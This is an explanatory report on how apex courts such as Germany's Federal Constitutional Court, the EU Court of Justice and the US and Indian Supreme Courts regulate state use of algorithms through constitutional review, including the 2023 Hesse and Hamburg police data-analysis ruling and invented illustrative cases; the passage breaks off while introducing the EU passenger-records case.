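# How Apex Courts Make AI Policy Through Constitutional Interpretation

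## What apex courts are and how their rulings become rules about AI

An apex court is a court whose ruling on a question cannot be appealed further. Supreme courts and constitutional courts are apex courts, as are the Court of Justice of the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights on questions under their own treaties. These courts make policy on artificial intelligence whenever they rule on what a government may do with it. Their cases concern police software that links databases, cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, programs that score welfare claimants for fraud, and national registers of fingerprints and irises. Some of these systems are simpler than the label AI suggests, but they raise much the same legal questions.

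Judges have seldom had laws written specifically for AI to apply. They rely on guarantees of privacy, equality and fair procedure, most of which are older than the technology, and their ruling on one system settles much of what other agencies may do with similar ones. The legal scholar Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, calls courts "ex-post regulators" of algorithms because they usually act once a system is in use. Some famous rulings come from lower courts. In 2020, for example, a Dutch district court ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

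### The courts and their power of review

Constitutional review is a court's power to test laws and official acts against a constitution, or against a rights instrument that ranks above ordinary legislation. Democracy Reporting International's *Constitutional Review in New Democracies* (2013) calls it "a standard component of a democracy". Its origins vary by country, and in Denmark, where the constitution does not mention the power, courts established it through their own precedents.

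Countries organise review in two main ways. Under the diffuse model, any ordinary court may refuse to apply an unconstitutional law, and a supreme court hears the final appeal, as in the United States. Under the concentrated model, only a separate constitutional court can strike down a statute, as in Austria and Germany. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's expert body on constitutional law, has generally favoured a separate court, though its *Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) states that there is no single right model.

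A supreme court that hears a whole appeal can often avoid the constitutional question, for instance by finding that the agency had no statutory power to buy the software. A constitutional court cannot decide a case on such grounds. *The Federal Constitutional Court of the Federal Republic of Germany*, which Zeidler wrote as that court's president, describes the court's jurisdiction as exclusively constitutional. The judges decide whether the law and its application respect the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, not whether the police suspected the right person. They applied this test in 2023 when they ruled on police data analysis.

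Courts can also review a law before it takes effect. In 2018 the Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, examined a new law that let public bodies take some decisions by algorithm alone. As Gentile recounts, the Council upheld the law because of its safeguards, which required agencies to disclose the use of an algorithm and be able to explain in detail how it had processed the person's data.

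The Court of Justice interprets EU law and can annul it. In rights cases it applies the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which became binding in 2009. Most cases reach the Court when a national court, unsure what an EU law means or whether it is valid, pauses its own case and refers the question to the Court. National courts of last instance must generally refer such questions. *A Constructive Dialogue* (Lenaerts, 2026), written by the Court's president, defends this exchange as the proper way for national judges to settle disagreements with the Court.

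The Court of Justice of the European Union tests EU legislation against fundamental rights or interprets it in their light, even when the legislation is older than the binding Charter, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), for example, the court struck down a directive that made telecom companies store data about everyone's communications. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, but EU data-protection law often brings a benefits algorithm within the Charter's reach even if the algorithm otherwise rests purely on national law.

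The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Individuals can apply directly to the court once they have exhausted domestic legal remedies. The court cannot void a national law, but it can find that a state has violated the Convention and may award compensation. The state must then remedy the violation.

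### How one judgment binds others

A judgment settles a dispute between parties, and views on whom it binds range from only those parties to everyone. Ismailov (2025), in *The Effect of Decisions of Constitutional Review Bodies on Persons*, finds that the boundary between the narrow and wide approaches is not absolute and depends heavily on national practice.

In common-law countries such as the United States and India, precedent turns a court's ruling into a general rule. Lower courts must follow the reasoning of the court above them in later cases of the same kind, so a ruling on one city's cameras also applies to another city's, unless a lawyer can show a legally relevant difference.

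Germany goes further. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Effect of decisions*, the court's rulings bind all courts and public authorities, though generally only for the case in question. Rulings on whether legislation is constitutional have the force of law and appear in the Federal Law Gazette. The court normally declares an unconstitutional law void from the outset. If the resulting gap would do more harm than the law itself, or if the legislature could fix the defect in several ways, the court may instead declare the law "incompatible" with the Basic Law and set a date after which nobody may apply it. In rare cases it writes the transitional rules itself, which comes close to legislating.

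In the *Southwest State* case of 1951, the German judges held that their judgment and its reasons bound parliament too, so it could not pass another law with the same content. Kommers and Miller report that the case has been compared to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court asserted the power of judicial review. The Venice Commission now treats the bar on re-enacting a voided law as a general standard.

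A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg formally binds only the state that lost. Other states often adjust anyway. Dutch authorities, for example, frequently draw conclusions from judgments against other countries. The court's registry encourages this in its *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), where it describes the judgments as serving to "develop the rules" of the Convention as well as to decide cases. A ruling has no legal force outside the court's territory, but judges read one another's rulings. Proportionality, the test described below, spread from German law to Canada, South Africa and India largely by imitation.

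Gentile argues that judgments resolve individual cases but do not always answer the wider regulatory question, and that legislation applying to everyone can protect people more effectively.

When a court interprets a statute, the legislature can respond by rewriting it with an ordinary majority. After a constitutional ruling, it must amend the constitution, persuade the court to change its mind, or live within the ruling. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled against an algorithm that had sent higher-scoring teachers to distant schools while lower-scoring ones stayed near home. The judges relied on principles of administrative law, such as the duty to make an algorithm comprehensible, and parliament has more room to adjust such principles than a constitutional right. Rulings by the Court of Justice often fall between statutory and constitutional interpretation.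 When the court interprets a directive in the light of the Charter, EU legislators can still amend the directive, but only within the limits the Charter sets.

### Rights, legality and proportionality

Five rights recur in cases about algorithms. Privacy limits how far the state may watch and search people. Data protection governs what an authority does with personal information after obtaining it, and the Charter lists it separately from privacy. Equality matters when a system treats one group worse than another, even if nobody intended it. Due process requires a fair procedure, with notice of a decision, reasons for it and a real chance to contest it. The fifth is freedom of expression, which surveillance can damage without censoring anyone. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police had used facial recognition to find a lone demonstrator, and the European Court of Human Rights saw a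 possible "chilling effect" on other people's readiness to protest.

Most of these rights have exceptions. Article 8 of the Convention, on private life, allows a public authority to interfere only where this is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as public safety, the economic wellbeing of the country or the prevention of crime. Courts have developed each of these phrases into a legal test.

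The first phrase is the source of the legality requirement, the rule that any interference with a right needs a basis in law that is clear and foreseeable enough to prevent arbitrary use. In *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, a 2021 judgment on the bulk interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights required a basis in domestic law, rather than a mere practice, and a law that the person concerned can find and whose effects they can foresee. How precise the law must be depends on its subject. The Venice Commission expects the most precision in criminal law and accepts that people may need professional advice to understand the rules. It also holds that law must regulate any use of AI by public authorities. By that standard, an agency that uses a scoring tool without a law regulating its use fails the requirement, even if the tool is accurate.

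Proportionality comes next and has four steps. The interference must pursue a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it advances the aim at least somewhat. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would serve the aim as well. It must not be excessive, meaning that the gain justifies the harm to the people affected. The state needs a stronger justification for more intrusive tools, and in *Glukhin v. Russia* the Strasbourg court demanded the highest level of justification for live facial recognition, in which cameras check faces as people pass. That court tends to combine the later steps into the single question of whether the interference is necessary in a democratic society, while American judges mostly use other tests, such as whether a police search was unreasonable.

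### An invented case, from deployment to response

A constitutional case about an algorithm has six stages. A government deploys a system, somebody challenges it, judges choose the legal test, the parties present evidence, the court issues an order, and the government responds.

In a hypothetical country, the housing-benefit agency supports 400,000 households. It buys a program that gives each household a fraud score from 0 to 100. If a household scores above 80, its payments stop until an investigator has visited, a wait of about eleven weeks. The only legal basis for this is a line in the benefits statute that lets the agency "verify claims by suitable means".

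A night cleaner whose hours change every week gets a score past the cutoff, falls behind with the rent and sues. Two lower courts reject the claim because they regard the score as an internal aid for staff. The constitutional court rules in the fourth year.

The court has to choose a test. The program combines wage, tenancy and school records that other offices collected for other purposes, so privacy and data protection are both at stake. The agency will probably fail on legality, since nobody could tell from the words "suitable means" which records it would use or that a score could stop a payment. The court could end the case there, but suppose it goes on to consider proportionality, for which it needs facts.

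The vendor pleads trade secrecy and refuses to reveal how the program weighs each record, but the agency's yearly figures are more useful anyway. The program flags 12,000 households a year, and investigators find an overpayment in 900 of them, or 7.5 per cent. Random checks find one in 3 per cent of households. The program therefore does better than chance, and the judges accept that it is suitable. Necessity is harder for the agency to show, because it could keep paying until the visit and reclaim any excess later. The agency answers that money is difficult to recover once paid. Reasonable judges could disagree about how much that loss should weigh against the harm to the 11,100 households a year that lose their income even though investigators find no overpayment.

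This court finds a violation. It could void the provision, or leave it in force for twelve months while parliament writes a better one. It could also read the provision down, which means upholding it but giving it a narrower meaning than its words allow, so that a score may prompt a visit but never stop a payment. Parliament might respond with a detailed statute that lists the permitted records. The agency might drop the program, or rename the score a "priority list" and keep using it. The tax office, which uses a similar score, might change its practice or wait to be sued.

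### Legitimacy, technical competence, speed and durability

Whether judges were the right people to decide the matter is a separate question from whether they decided it well. Four criteria help compare court-made rules with statutes.

Legitimacy is a body's rightful claim to make rules for others. The Venice Commission says democracy requires that statutes passed by elected representatives should normally regulate issues important to society, but constitutional judges do not stand for election. Defenders of judicial review reply that rights exist to limit majorities. They can add that parliament chooses many constitutional judges by a qualified majority, often two thirds.

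Technical competence is a body's ability to find out and understand how a system works and what it does. Constitutional courts often have eight to fifteen members, who are generally lawyers. In the invented case, the judges never saw the inside of the program. Legislators are not engineers either, but they can commission studies before they vote and leave the detail to a specialised agency. The Venice Commission considers expert knowledge one good reason to delegate rule-making in this way.

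Speed here means the time between the deployment of a system and a binding rule about it. In the cleaner's case, the agency stopped payments without cause some 44,000 times over four years. The duty to try other courts first protects constitutional courts from too many complaints, but it also lengthens the wait. A legislature can act within months, but it can also put the subject off indefinitely. A constitutional court with an admissible complaint must eventually answer it, and Gentile credits courts with partly making up for legislative inaction on AI.

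A rule's durability depends on how long it survives in law and whether officials follow it. Constitutional rulings tend to survive because an ordinary majority cannot repeal them, but compliance is less certain. If the housing agency renames its score and keeps stopping payments, the ruling is still good law, but the next cleaner has to bring a new lawsuit.

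## How a challenge to an algorithm reaches an apex court, and how long it takes

The night cleaner in the invented case sued when the payments stopped, and the constitutional court took up the complaint only after the cleaner had lost twice. Few of the best-known cases began this way. French deputies, a retired Indian judge and a man who robbed a credit union have all challenged such a system before an apex court, and each one's route there limited what the judges could see.

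### Routes to the court

In France, a challenge can reach the Constitutional Council before the system is used. Sixty members of either chamber can refer a law to the Council after parliament passes it but before it takes effect, and the Council then has a month to rule. Parliament passed the law for the 2024 Olympic Games on 12 April 2023. One article allowed software to scan camera footage of large public events for signs of danger, as an experiment until 31 March 2025. More than sixty deputies referred the law on 17 April, and the Council ruled on 17 May.

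At that stage the judges had only the text of the law and did not know what the software would flag, because the law left the list of events to a later government decree. The deputies objected to this gap. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Council accepted this arrangement but told the government to pick only events that software can detect without biometric data. It added that it could examine the scheme again in the light of the official evaluation. A law already in force can also reach the Council if a party to an ordinary lawsuit contests it, as the national students' union did in 2020 over the secrecy of universities' admissions algorithms.

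Germany's main route is the individual constitutional complaint. People can challenge a statute itself if it affects them directly and they file within a year of its taking effect. The state of Hesse bought an analysis platform from the American company Palantir in 2017 and amended its law in 2018 to give the platform its own legal basis. *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*, a page by the Berlin civil liberties litigation group GFF, dates the amendment to 4 July 2018. GFF filed its complaint on 2 July 2019.

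On this route the judges consider everything the law's wording would permit, whatever the police currently do. GFF recounts that Hesse's officials repeatedly assured the court that the platform used no artificial intelligence. These assurances carried little weight, because the law would have let them add it at any time. In the same judgment the court struck down Hamburg's almost identical provision, which the Hamburg police had never used.

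India's constitution lets people go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce a fundamental right. Since about 1980 the court has also heard public-interest petitions from people acting on behalf of others who cannot easily sue. In 2012 K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, petitioned against Aadhaar, the register that gives each resident a twelve-digit number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. Others joined, and the court eventually reviewed the whole programme, from enrolment to welfare payments and bank accounts. It relied on sworn statements from the two sides for its facts, and no trial judge had tested them.

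In the United States, a challenge usually begins with a single incident and reaches the Supreme Court with a detailed trial record. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses had seen him walk over from a nearby church, talking on a mobile phone. Several weeks later police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company, in this case Google, to hand over data on the phones that were near a place at a given time. The data led them to Okello Chatrie. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain such records. The trial record in a case like this shows in detail what police asked Google for and what they did with the data, but it contains very little about the other geofence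 warrants that police obtain.

The Court of Justice of the European Union depends on national judges to write the questions it answers. In October 2021 an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked whether the credit agency SCHUFA had itself made an automated decision when it scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The Court of Justice answered in December 2023, relying on the Wiesbaden court's account of the facts, and the case went back to Wiesbaden for a decision.

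### Who may sue, and who knows enough to sue

A court will hear a case only from someone entitled to bring it, a requirement called standing. In a ruling on the police law of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, the Federal Constitutional Court required, as it usually does, that the law affect the complainants directly, personally and at present, and that they first exhaust any remedies available in the ordinary courts.

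Secret surveillance makes these conditions hard to meet, because people cannot challenge a measure they don't know about. In its 2004 ruling on the bugging of homes, the Federal Constitutional Court therefore let people challenge the law itself if they could show some likelihood that it would affect them. The US Supreme Court applied a much stricter test in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), dismissing a challenge to a foreign-intelligence law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who sued could not show that interception of their own communications was "certainly impending". This difference helps explain why Germany's leading rulings on police software come from complaints against statutes, while America's leading rulings on location data come from challenges by people the government had already prosecuted.

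People with good reason to worry about surveillance can fail even the German standing test. In the 2022 case on Bavaria's intelligence service, the complainants belonged to organisations under surveillance that the service's own annual reports mentioned. The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) still refused to hear several of their objections, partly because they had not sufficiently demonstrated standing. The court's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022) turned away a complaint against the Hesse police's spyware powers because the complainants had not substantiated it well enough. When GFF challenged Hesse's intelligence law, the state chancellery replied that the complainants had given no reason to think anyone would bug their homes or hack their devices and pass the results on. GFF (2022) answered that its complaint concerned what the service could do with such data afterwards.

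Standing also limits what a successful complaint can achieve. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) on Hesse and Hamburg, the Federal Constitutional Court examined only the threshold for interference, meaning the facts that must exist before police may run an analysis to prevent future crimes. It rejected the other objections as inadmissible because the complainants had not shown clearly enough how a violation might arise, so it did not consider whether the safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems, which change their own rules from data.

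Most people whom a system scores or searches never reach these rules because they do not know it has happened. In its submission on the Hesse law, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, argued that each query searches the merged database in a way that means everyone in it must count as affected, and that outsiders cannot see this happening. Even people who know they were refused something may not learn why. BOSCO, the program that decides which Spanish households get a discount on their electricity bills, rejects applicants without giving reasons.

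That leaves much of the work to organisations. GFF "initiates, coordinates and funds" cases and matches suitable claimants with lawyers, according to FIfF's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Polizeigesetz und Verfassungsschutzgesetz Hessen eingelegt* (2019), a press release from a computer scientists' association that supported the Hesse complaint. The seven Hesse complainants included a lawyer, a board member of an internet industry association and a retired teacher whom the intelligence service had watched since her youth. GFF also brought the Hamburg complaint with a journalists' union and other groups, as its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* describes. Campaigners had a smaller part in Chatrie's case, where the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, filed a friend-of-the-court brief with the American Civil Liberties Union and others,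 according to EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* (2026).

The exceptions are people who saw the system's output used against them. Chatrie learned of the search because prosecutors needed the evidence, and the SCHUFA claimant had been refused a loan.

The Spanish transparency foundation Civio avoided the standing requirement by requesting BOSCO's source code in 2018 under a law that lets anyone request public documents. It therefore never had to present a household that the program had wrongly refused. The ministry did not reply, and in February 2019 the transparency council granted access to the technical documents but not the code. Civio lost in an administrative court in December 2021 and in the National High Court in April 2024, then won in the Supreme Court in September 2025.

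Organised litigation makes the cases courts decide an unrepresentative sample of the systems in use. Campaigners choose targets with a clear legal flaw and claimants whom a judge will understand, because most complaints fail. Werner Finger, a constitutional lawyer, said at a Stiftung Forum Recht event (2026) that fewer than two per cent of German constitutional complaints had succeeded in the past ten years.

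### The dates

The table below measures each case from the event that started it to the apex court's judgment.

| Case and court | Starting event | Judgment | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympics video analysis, French Constitutional Council | Referral, 17 April 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 30 days |
| SCHUFA credit score, Court of Justice | Reference, October 2021 | 7 December 2023 | 2 years 2 months |
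| Hamburg police data analysis, Federal Constitutional Court | Complaint, November 2020 | 16 February 2023 | 2 years 3 months |
| Hesse police data analysis, Federal Constitutional Court | Complaint, 2 July 2019 | 16 February 2023 | 3 years 7 months |
| Aadhaar, Supreme Court of India | First petition, 2012 | 26 September 2018 | about 6 years |
| BOSCO source code, Supreme Court of Spain | Request to the ministry, 2018 | 9 September 2025 | about 7 years |
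| Chatrie, US Supreme Court | Robbery, May 2019 | 29 June 2026 | 7 years 1 month |

The cases that took longest had to go through lower courts first. Only about seventeen months of the BOSCO case passed between the National High Court's ruling and the Supreme Court's. Chatrie's case is still open because the justices sent the question of whether the warrant was reasonable back to the appeals court. The Hesse complaint went straight to the Federal Constitutional Court, where it still took more than three and a half years.

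An apex court's first ruling on an unfamiliar technology takes much longer than its average case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) put the average length of proceedings at 16.7 months in 2025, down from 17.7 in 2024. The Austrian Constitutional Court's *Activity Report of the Constitutional Court 2024* (2025) put its average at 79 days in 2024, although 71 per cent of that year's new cases concerned asylum and immigration.

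The European Union's AI Act is the obvious legislative comparison. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates its signature to 13 June 2024, and it entered into force that August, with most of its rules due to apply later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then amended the Act to move several of the application dates.

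| Step in the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | unchanged | 3 years 2 months |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including many in policing and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
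| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 | unchanged | 9 years 3 months |

The amendment's stated reasons for the delay are that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have applied. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as artificial. The Commission had proposed the changes only in November 2025, so EU legislators can act within eight months when they are postponing a deadline that is close.

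The AI Act took a few months less from proposal to signature than the Hesse complaint took from filing to judgment. But a signed law does little for the person being scored until its duties start, so it is fairer to count to the date of application. Counted that way, the high-risk rules for public benefits and policing will take six years and seven months, about as long as the slowest court cases. They will then cover a great many systems across 27 countries, whereas the Hesse ruling dealt with one clause in each of two state laws, though other states had to take note of its reasoning.

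The length of the delay also depends on when the count starts. Hesse's platform had been running for more than five years when the court ruled. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were in use before its rules apply, unless their design changes significantly, but it gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply. If the Act covers the Hesse platform at all, which is doubtful if the officials were right that it contains no AI, its duties could take effect thirteen years after the purchase. Hesse's parliament passed a law within about a year of the purchase, but the court found that law unconstitutional.

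### What happens while a case is pending

A system usually stays in use while it is being challenged in court. At the hearing in December 2022, Hesse reported that its platform was used about 14,000 times a year, 12,000 of them under the clause the court later rejected. If that rate was typical, police ran about 43,000 analyses under the clause between the complaint and the ruling.

Courts can issue interim orders to limit such harm, but they hesitate to suspend a statute. German constitutional judges compare the damage from suspending a law that later proves valid with the damage from leaving in force one that later proves void, and they suspend only if the second would clearly be greater. This comparison tends to favour the police, because suspending a valid police power might allow a preventable crime, while the harm from surveillance is spread thinly over many people. The Bavarian Constitutional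 Court, the highest court on that state's own constitution, refused to suspend the 2017 and 2018 changes to Bavaria's police law. In the Hesse case, the court imposed restrictions in the judgment itself, letting police keep using the clause until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on strict conditions.

French law offers a quicker remedy once a system is in use. A prefect, the state's representative in a département, must authorise each use of the Olympics software, and an urgent-applications judge can suspend the authorisation.

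India's Supreme Court issued several interim orders on Aadhaar. In September 2013 it ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking the number, and in 2015 it limited the number's use to a short list of welfare schemes and required enrolment to remain voluntary. Petitioners returned to complain that agencies were demanding the number anyway. Enrolment passed one billion people in April 2016, well over two years before the judgment. By the time the court ruled, much of the welfare state relied on Aadhaar, and an order to dismantle it would have been far more disruptive than in 2012.

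The law can also change during a case. India's parliament passed a statute for Aadhaar in March 2016, more than three years after the first petition, so the petitioners then had to challenge the new act. The case had also stalled on the preliminary question of whether the constitution contained a right to privacy. The government argued that it did not, and in August 2015 the judges referred the question to a larger bench, which rejected the government's argument two years later. In Bavaria, the legislature substantially amended the intelligence law in June 2018, eleven months after the complaint and almost four years before the ruling.

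Technology can also change while a case is on appeal. In December 2023, during Chatrie's appeal, Google announced that it would store users' location history on their own phones by default, which leaves the company with far less to hand over. The 2026 ruling still matters for other companies that hold such records, but by then police could no longer search Google's records in the same way.

Other agencies may also adopt a tool before the court has ruled on it. According to GFF, North Rhine-Westphalia was already using comparable software at the time of the Hesse judgment. Bavaria was preparing its own system, and on the day of the ruling its interior minister promised a legal basis that would take full account of the judgment (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023). GFF has since challenged Bavaria's rules too, and that complaint is pending.

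## Police data analysis and the proportionality test

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that police may use software that links their databases, but objected that the laws of Hesse and Hamburg demanded too little before an officer could start a search. To explain why, the court worked out how much justification any automated data analysis needs, from a simple look-up to a program that rates how dangerous people are.

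### What hessenDATA does

Police in Hesse keep records in several separate systems, each with its own purpose and authorised users. hessenDATA, the state's version of Palantir's Gotham software, copies three of them into one pool and updates the copies at regular intervals. One contains law-enforcement records and another data for future investigations. The third is the case management system, where officers log almost everything they deal with, so it also contains the names of witnesses, people who reported a crime and people who were in a traffic accident.

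Officers can add other material, including the contents of seized phones and the results of cell-tower queries, which list the phones that connected to a tower. The federal data protection officer told the court that a single query yields about 100,000 pieces of data, and Hesse still had access to two years of this data. In all, 2,099 people could use the platform, most of them criminal investigators. The software had no direct connection to the internet, and files from other states or from abroad came in only on request.

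Hesse's legislators had a serious reason for allowing police data analysis. Between 2000 and 2007 a neo-Nazi group, the NSU, murdered ten people in cities across Germany, and police did not link the crimes to the group until 2011. The explanatory notes to the draft law cited the murders as evidence that police systems did not share information.

### Why searching old records needs a new justification

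The right at stake is informational self-determination, which gives people a say over who uses their personal data and for what. The court derived it from the Basic Law's protection of personality and human dignity in a 1983 case about the census. The police interfere with this right when they collect a record. A state could argue that a later search of lawfully collected records does not interfere with it any further, and the usual German rule on reusing data partly supports this argument.

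Purpose limitation governs how police may reuse data they have already collected. If the same authority is doing the same task to protect the same interests, it may treat the data as a lead without meeting the original conditions again. If the purpose changes, the judges ask whether the constitution would allow police to collect the data afresh, by equally intrusive means, for the new purpose. For example, if officers tap an arms dealer's phone and overhear plans for a kidnapping, they may act on what they heard because a kidnapping is serious enough to justify a tap, but they may not use the recording to pursue a shoplifter. The rule is stricter for data from bugged homes and hacked devices, where each new use requires the kind of danger that would justify the bugging or hacking.

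Purpose limitation ties the severity of a search to how the police obtained the data. The judges held that this rule was not enough when police use powerful software. It dates from a time when people linked most records themselves, so staff time limited how much a force could learn. Police use analysis platforms to overcome that limit. Someone who complained about a noisy party, witnessed a crash and had a phone near a demonstration has left three unremarkable records. Software that joins them to thousands of others can start to show where that person goes and whom they know. The judges called the result "new, otherwise inaccessible information" and wrote that the process can come close to creating a full profile.

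The judges treated automated analysis as a separate interference, which needs its own justification in addition to the one for collecting the data. This interference affects everyone whose data the software processes, even if the police never look at their names.

Hesse and Hamburg had little trouble with the early steps of the proportionality test. Preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim, and the software is suitable because it can find warning signs that would otherwise go unnoticed. On necessity, the judges accepted that no milder method would produce the same information equally well. Hesse's government had argued that investigators of terrorism and organised crime face ever larger and more varied data, which they cannot search by hand in time. Nearly all of the judgment is about the final step, whether the gain justifies the harm.

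### What makes an analysis more or less severe

The severity of an analysis depends first on the amount and type of data. A data pool is more intrusive if it includes people who have given police no reason for suspicion, and Hesse's case management system held many such people. When asked about them, the state's interior ministry said that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because any record made a person involved. Legislators can lower the severity by leaving out biometric data, social networks or the files of intelligence services. They can also set deletion dates, limit who has access, or require officers to add files by hand for each case. The software checks a record in seconds and nothing further happens to people who don't match, which counts in its favour.

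The severity of the interference depends just as much on the method of analysis. An officer who types in a name and gets back the matching records is doing ordinary police work faster. The interference grows as the search moves away from the facts of a known case. A program may look for statistical anomalies across all the data, link them to other files and raise a suspicion the police had no earlier reason to hold. The judges considered the interference especially severe when software rates how dangerous a particular person is.

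Errors make the interference more severe because they expose uninvolved people to investigation. Discrimination does too, although the judges noted that automation can also prevent it. The remaining factor is traceability. If nobody can reconstruct why the software linked two people, nobody can find a mistake in the link, and neither the person affected nor a data protection officer can contest the result.

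Self-learning systems are the hardest to trace because they refine police profiles or create new ones as they run. The judges added that software with fixed rules can also be too complex for its users to follow. They saw a further risk that outsiders might access the data or manipulate it unnoticed if the software came from private companies or foreign states.

### The sliding scale

The court requires stronger reasons for more severe searches. The strength of those reasons depends on the threshold for interference and the weight of the interest that the police are protecting.

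| Severity of the analysis | Facts the police need | Interest they must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Serious: broad data, or methods that can build profiles or put uninvolved people under suspicion | An identifiable danger | Particularly weighty, such as life, limb, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious: the statute narrows both data and methods | Either an identifiable danger | At least considerable, such as preventing fairly serious crimes |
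| | Or something short of an identifiable danger | Particularly weighty |
| No separate interference: the search reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or only marks places | Enough to satisfy purpose limitation | The one that purpose limitation allows |

An identifiable danger does not require an imminent attack, but police must have specific facts that show what type of incident might happen and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. The facts must also point to people whom the police can identify well enough to aim the search mainly at them. The judges wrote that "assumptions based on general experience alone are not sufficient."

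Even the least intrusive search needs some justification specific to the case. The judges required transparency, legal protection and independent oversight at every level of intrusion. They also required officers to record in writing why they searched particular data to prevent particular crimes.

A state that wants the lower thresholds must put the limits on data and methods into the statute. An agency may settle technical details but must publish them. The judges reasoned that few people learn enough to sue, so the ordinary courts can rarely clarify a vague clause case by case. If the statute lets police search before a danger is identifiable, it must also explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

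Laws in Hesse and Hamburg let police analyse stored data in "justified individual cases" to prevent any offence on a list that parliament had drawn up for phone tapping. The list included some preparatory acts, which can be crimes before anyone is in danger. In its summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court wrote that the clauses let police create comprehensive profiles "with just one click". The court therefore treated the searches as potentially serious, and found that requiring a justified individual case fell far short of requiring an identifiable danger.

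### Why the judges looked at the statute and not at the software

Both states replied that their police did not do this. Hamburg's legislators had replaced the term "data analysis" with "data interpretation" to signal that they did not want self-learning algorithms, but the judges saw no real difference between the two terms. The argument that unlimited analysis was beyond the technology of the day also failed, because the judges measured severity by "the interferences that are legally possible".

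The evidence about Hesse's practice makes this approach easier to defend against the objection that it condemns a law for harm that nobody has done. The judgment leaves open whether hessenDATA had ever harmed an innocent person. The ministry explained that officers searched only when a listed crime had occurred, or facts suggested that it had, and they expected similar crimes to follow. This was narrower than what the clause allowed, but for some fields of crime the police simply assumed that further offences would follow, and they routinely treated everything on the platform as relevant to every search. Hesse had not published these practices, and the police could have changed them without asking parliament.

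A state can protect itself in advance by writing its own practice into the law, which weakens the objection. The judges told Hesse that its existing approach could be the starting point for a valid threshold once the statute limited the data and the methods.

### Three draft statutes on the scale

In an invented state, gangs blow up cash machines at night, often underneath occupied flats. Parliament is considering three drafts.

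The broad draft lets police "analyse stored data by automated means in justified cases to prevent serious crime". It sets no limit on data or methods, so the data covers two million people, including accident victims and witnesses. Suppose the software finds 36 of the 40 gang members and wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. The police would receive about 2,036 names, including some 2,000 people who have nothing to do with the explosions. The interference is serious, and the draft fails the proportionality test because it requires neither an identifiable danger nor a threat to a particularly weighty interest.

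Parliament could keep the wide pool of data and raise the threshold for searching it. Police could then search if an informant reported that two named people had bought detonators and were watching a bank branch below a block of flats. If three cash machines had exploded and police had no suspects, they could predict a fourth explosion but probably could not use the platform, at least for prevention. The higher threshold would therefore restrict police most in the cases where they would like the software's help.

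The matching draft narrows the power instead. The state police may search only their own files on people suspected of explosives offences or car theft and on their close contacts, about 5,000 people in all. Officers must start from a name, a number plate or a phone number, and the software may perform only one matching step. The draft also rules out self-learning systems and danger ratings. Even at the same error rate, the police would get about five wrong names.

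Because the interference is less serious, the draft has to meet only one of the two strict conditions. An explosion under a block of flats threatens life, so police may search before any danger is identifiable, for instance because the same car was near two of the explosions. They could not use the power against shoplifters, because the offence is too minor. A lawyer advising parliament would still hesitate to call the draft constitutional, because the judges listed the factors without weighting them and expressly left open what a lower threshold for a narrower power would have to contain.

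The map draft lets a program mark the streets where the next explosion is most likely, using only the dates, places and machine types of past ones. It yields no information about any individual, so purpose limitation alone may justify it. If the program also listed the people who live on the marked streets, the draft would move up the scale. Such maps may also lead police to send extra patrols to a poor district because of its past records, and those patrols then stop residents more often and produce more records. The scale is a weaker guide to this risk because it mainly measures what the state learns about any one person, and the harm depends little on that.

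### Passenger records and self-learning systems

Eight months before the German judgment, the Court of Justice ruled on software that screens air passengers. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data, such as itineraries and payment details, to national units. These units check the data against police databases and against "pre-determined criteria", which describe travel patterns that might indicate terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human-rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice in October 2019.

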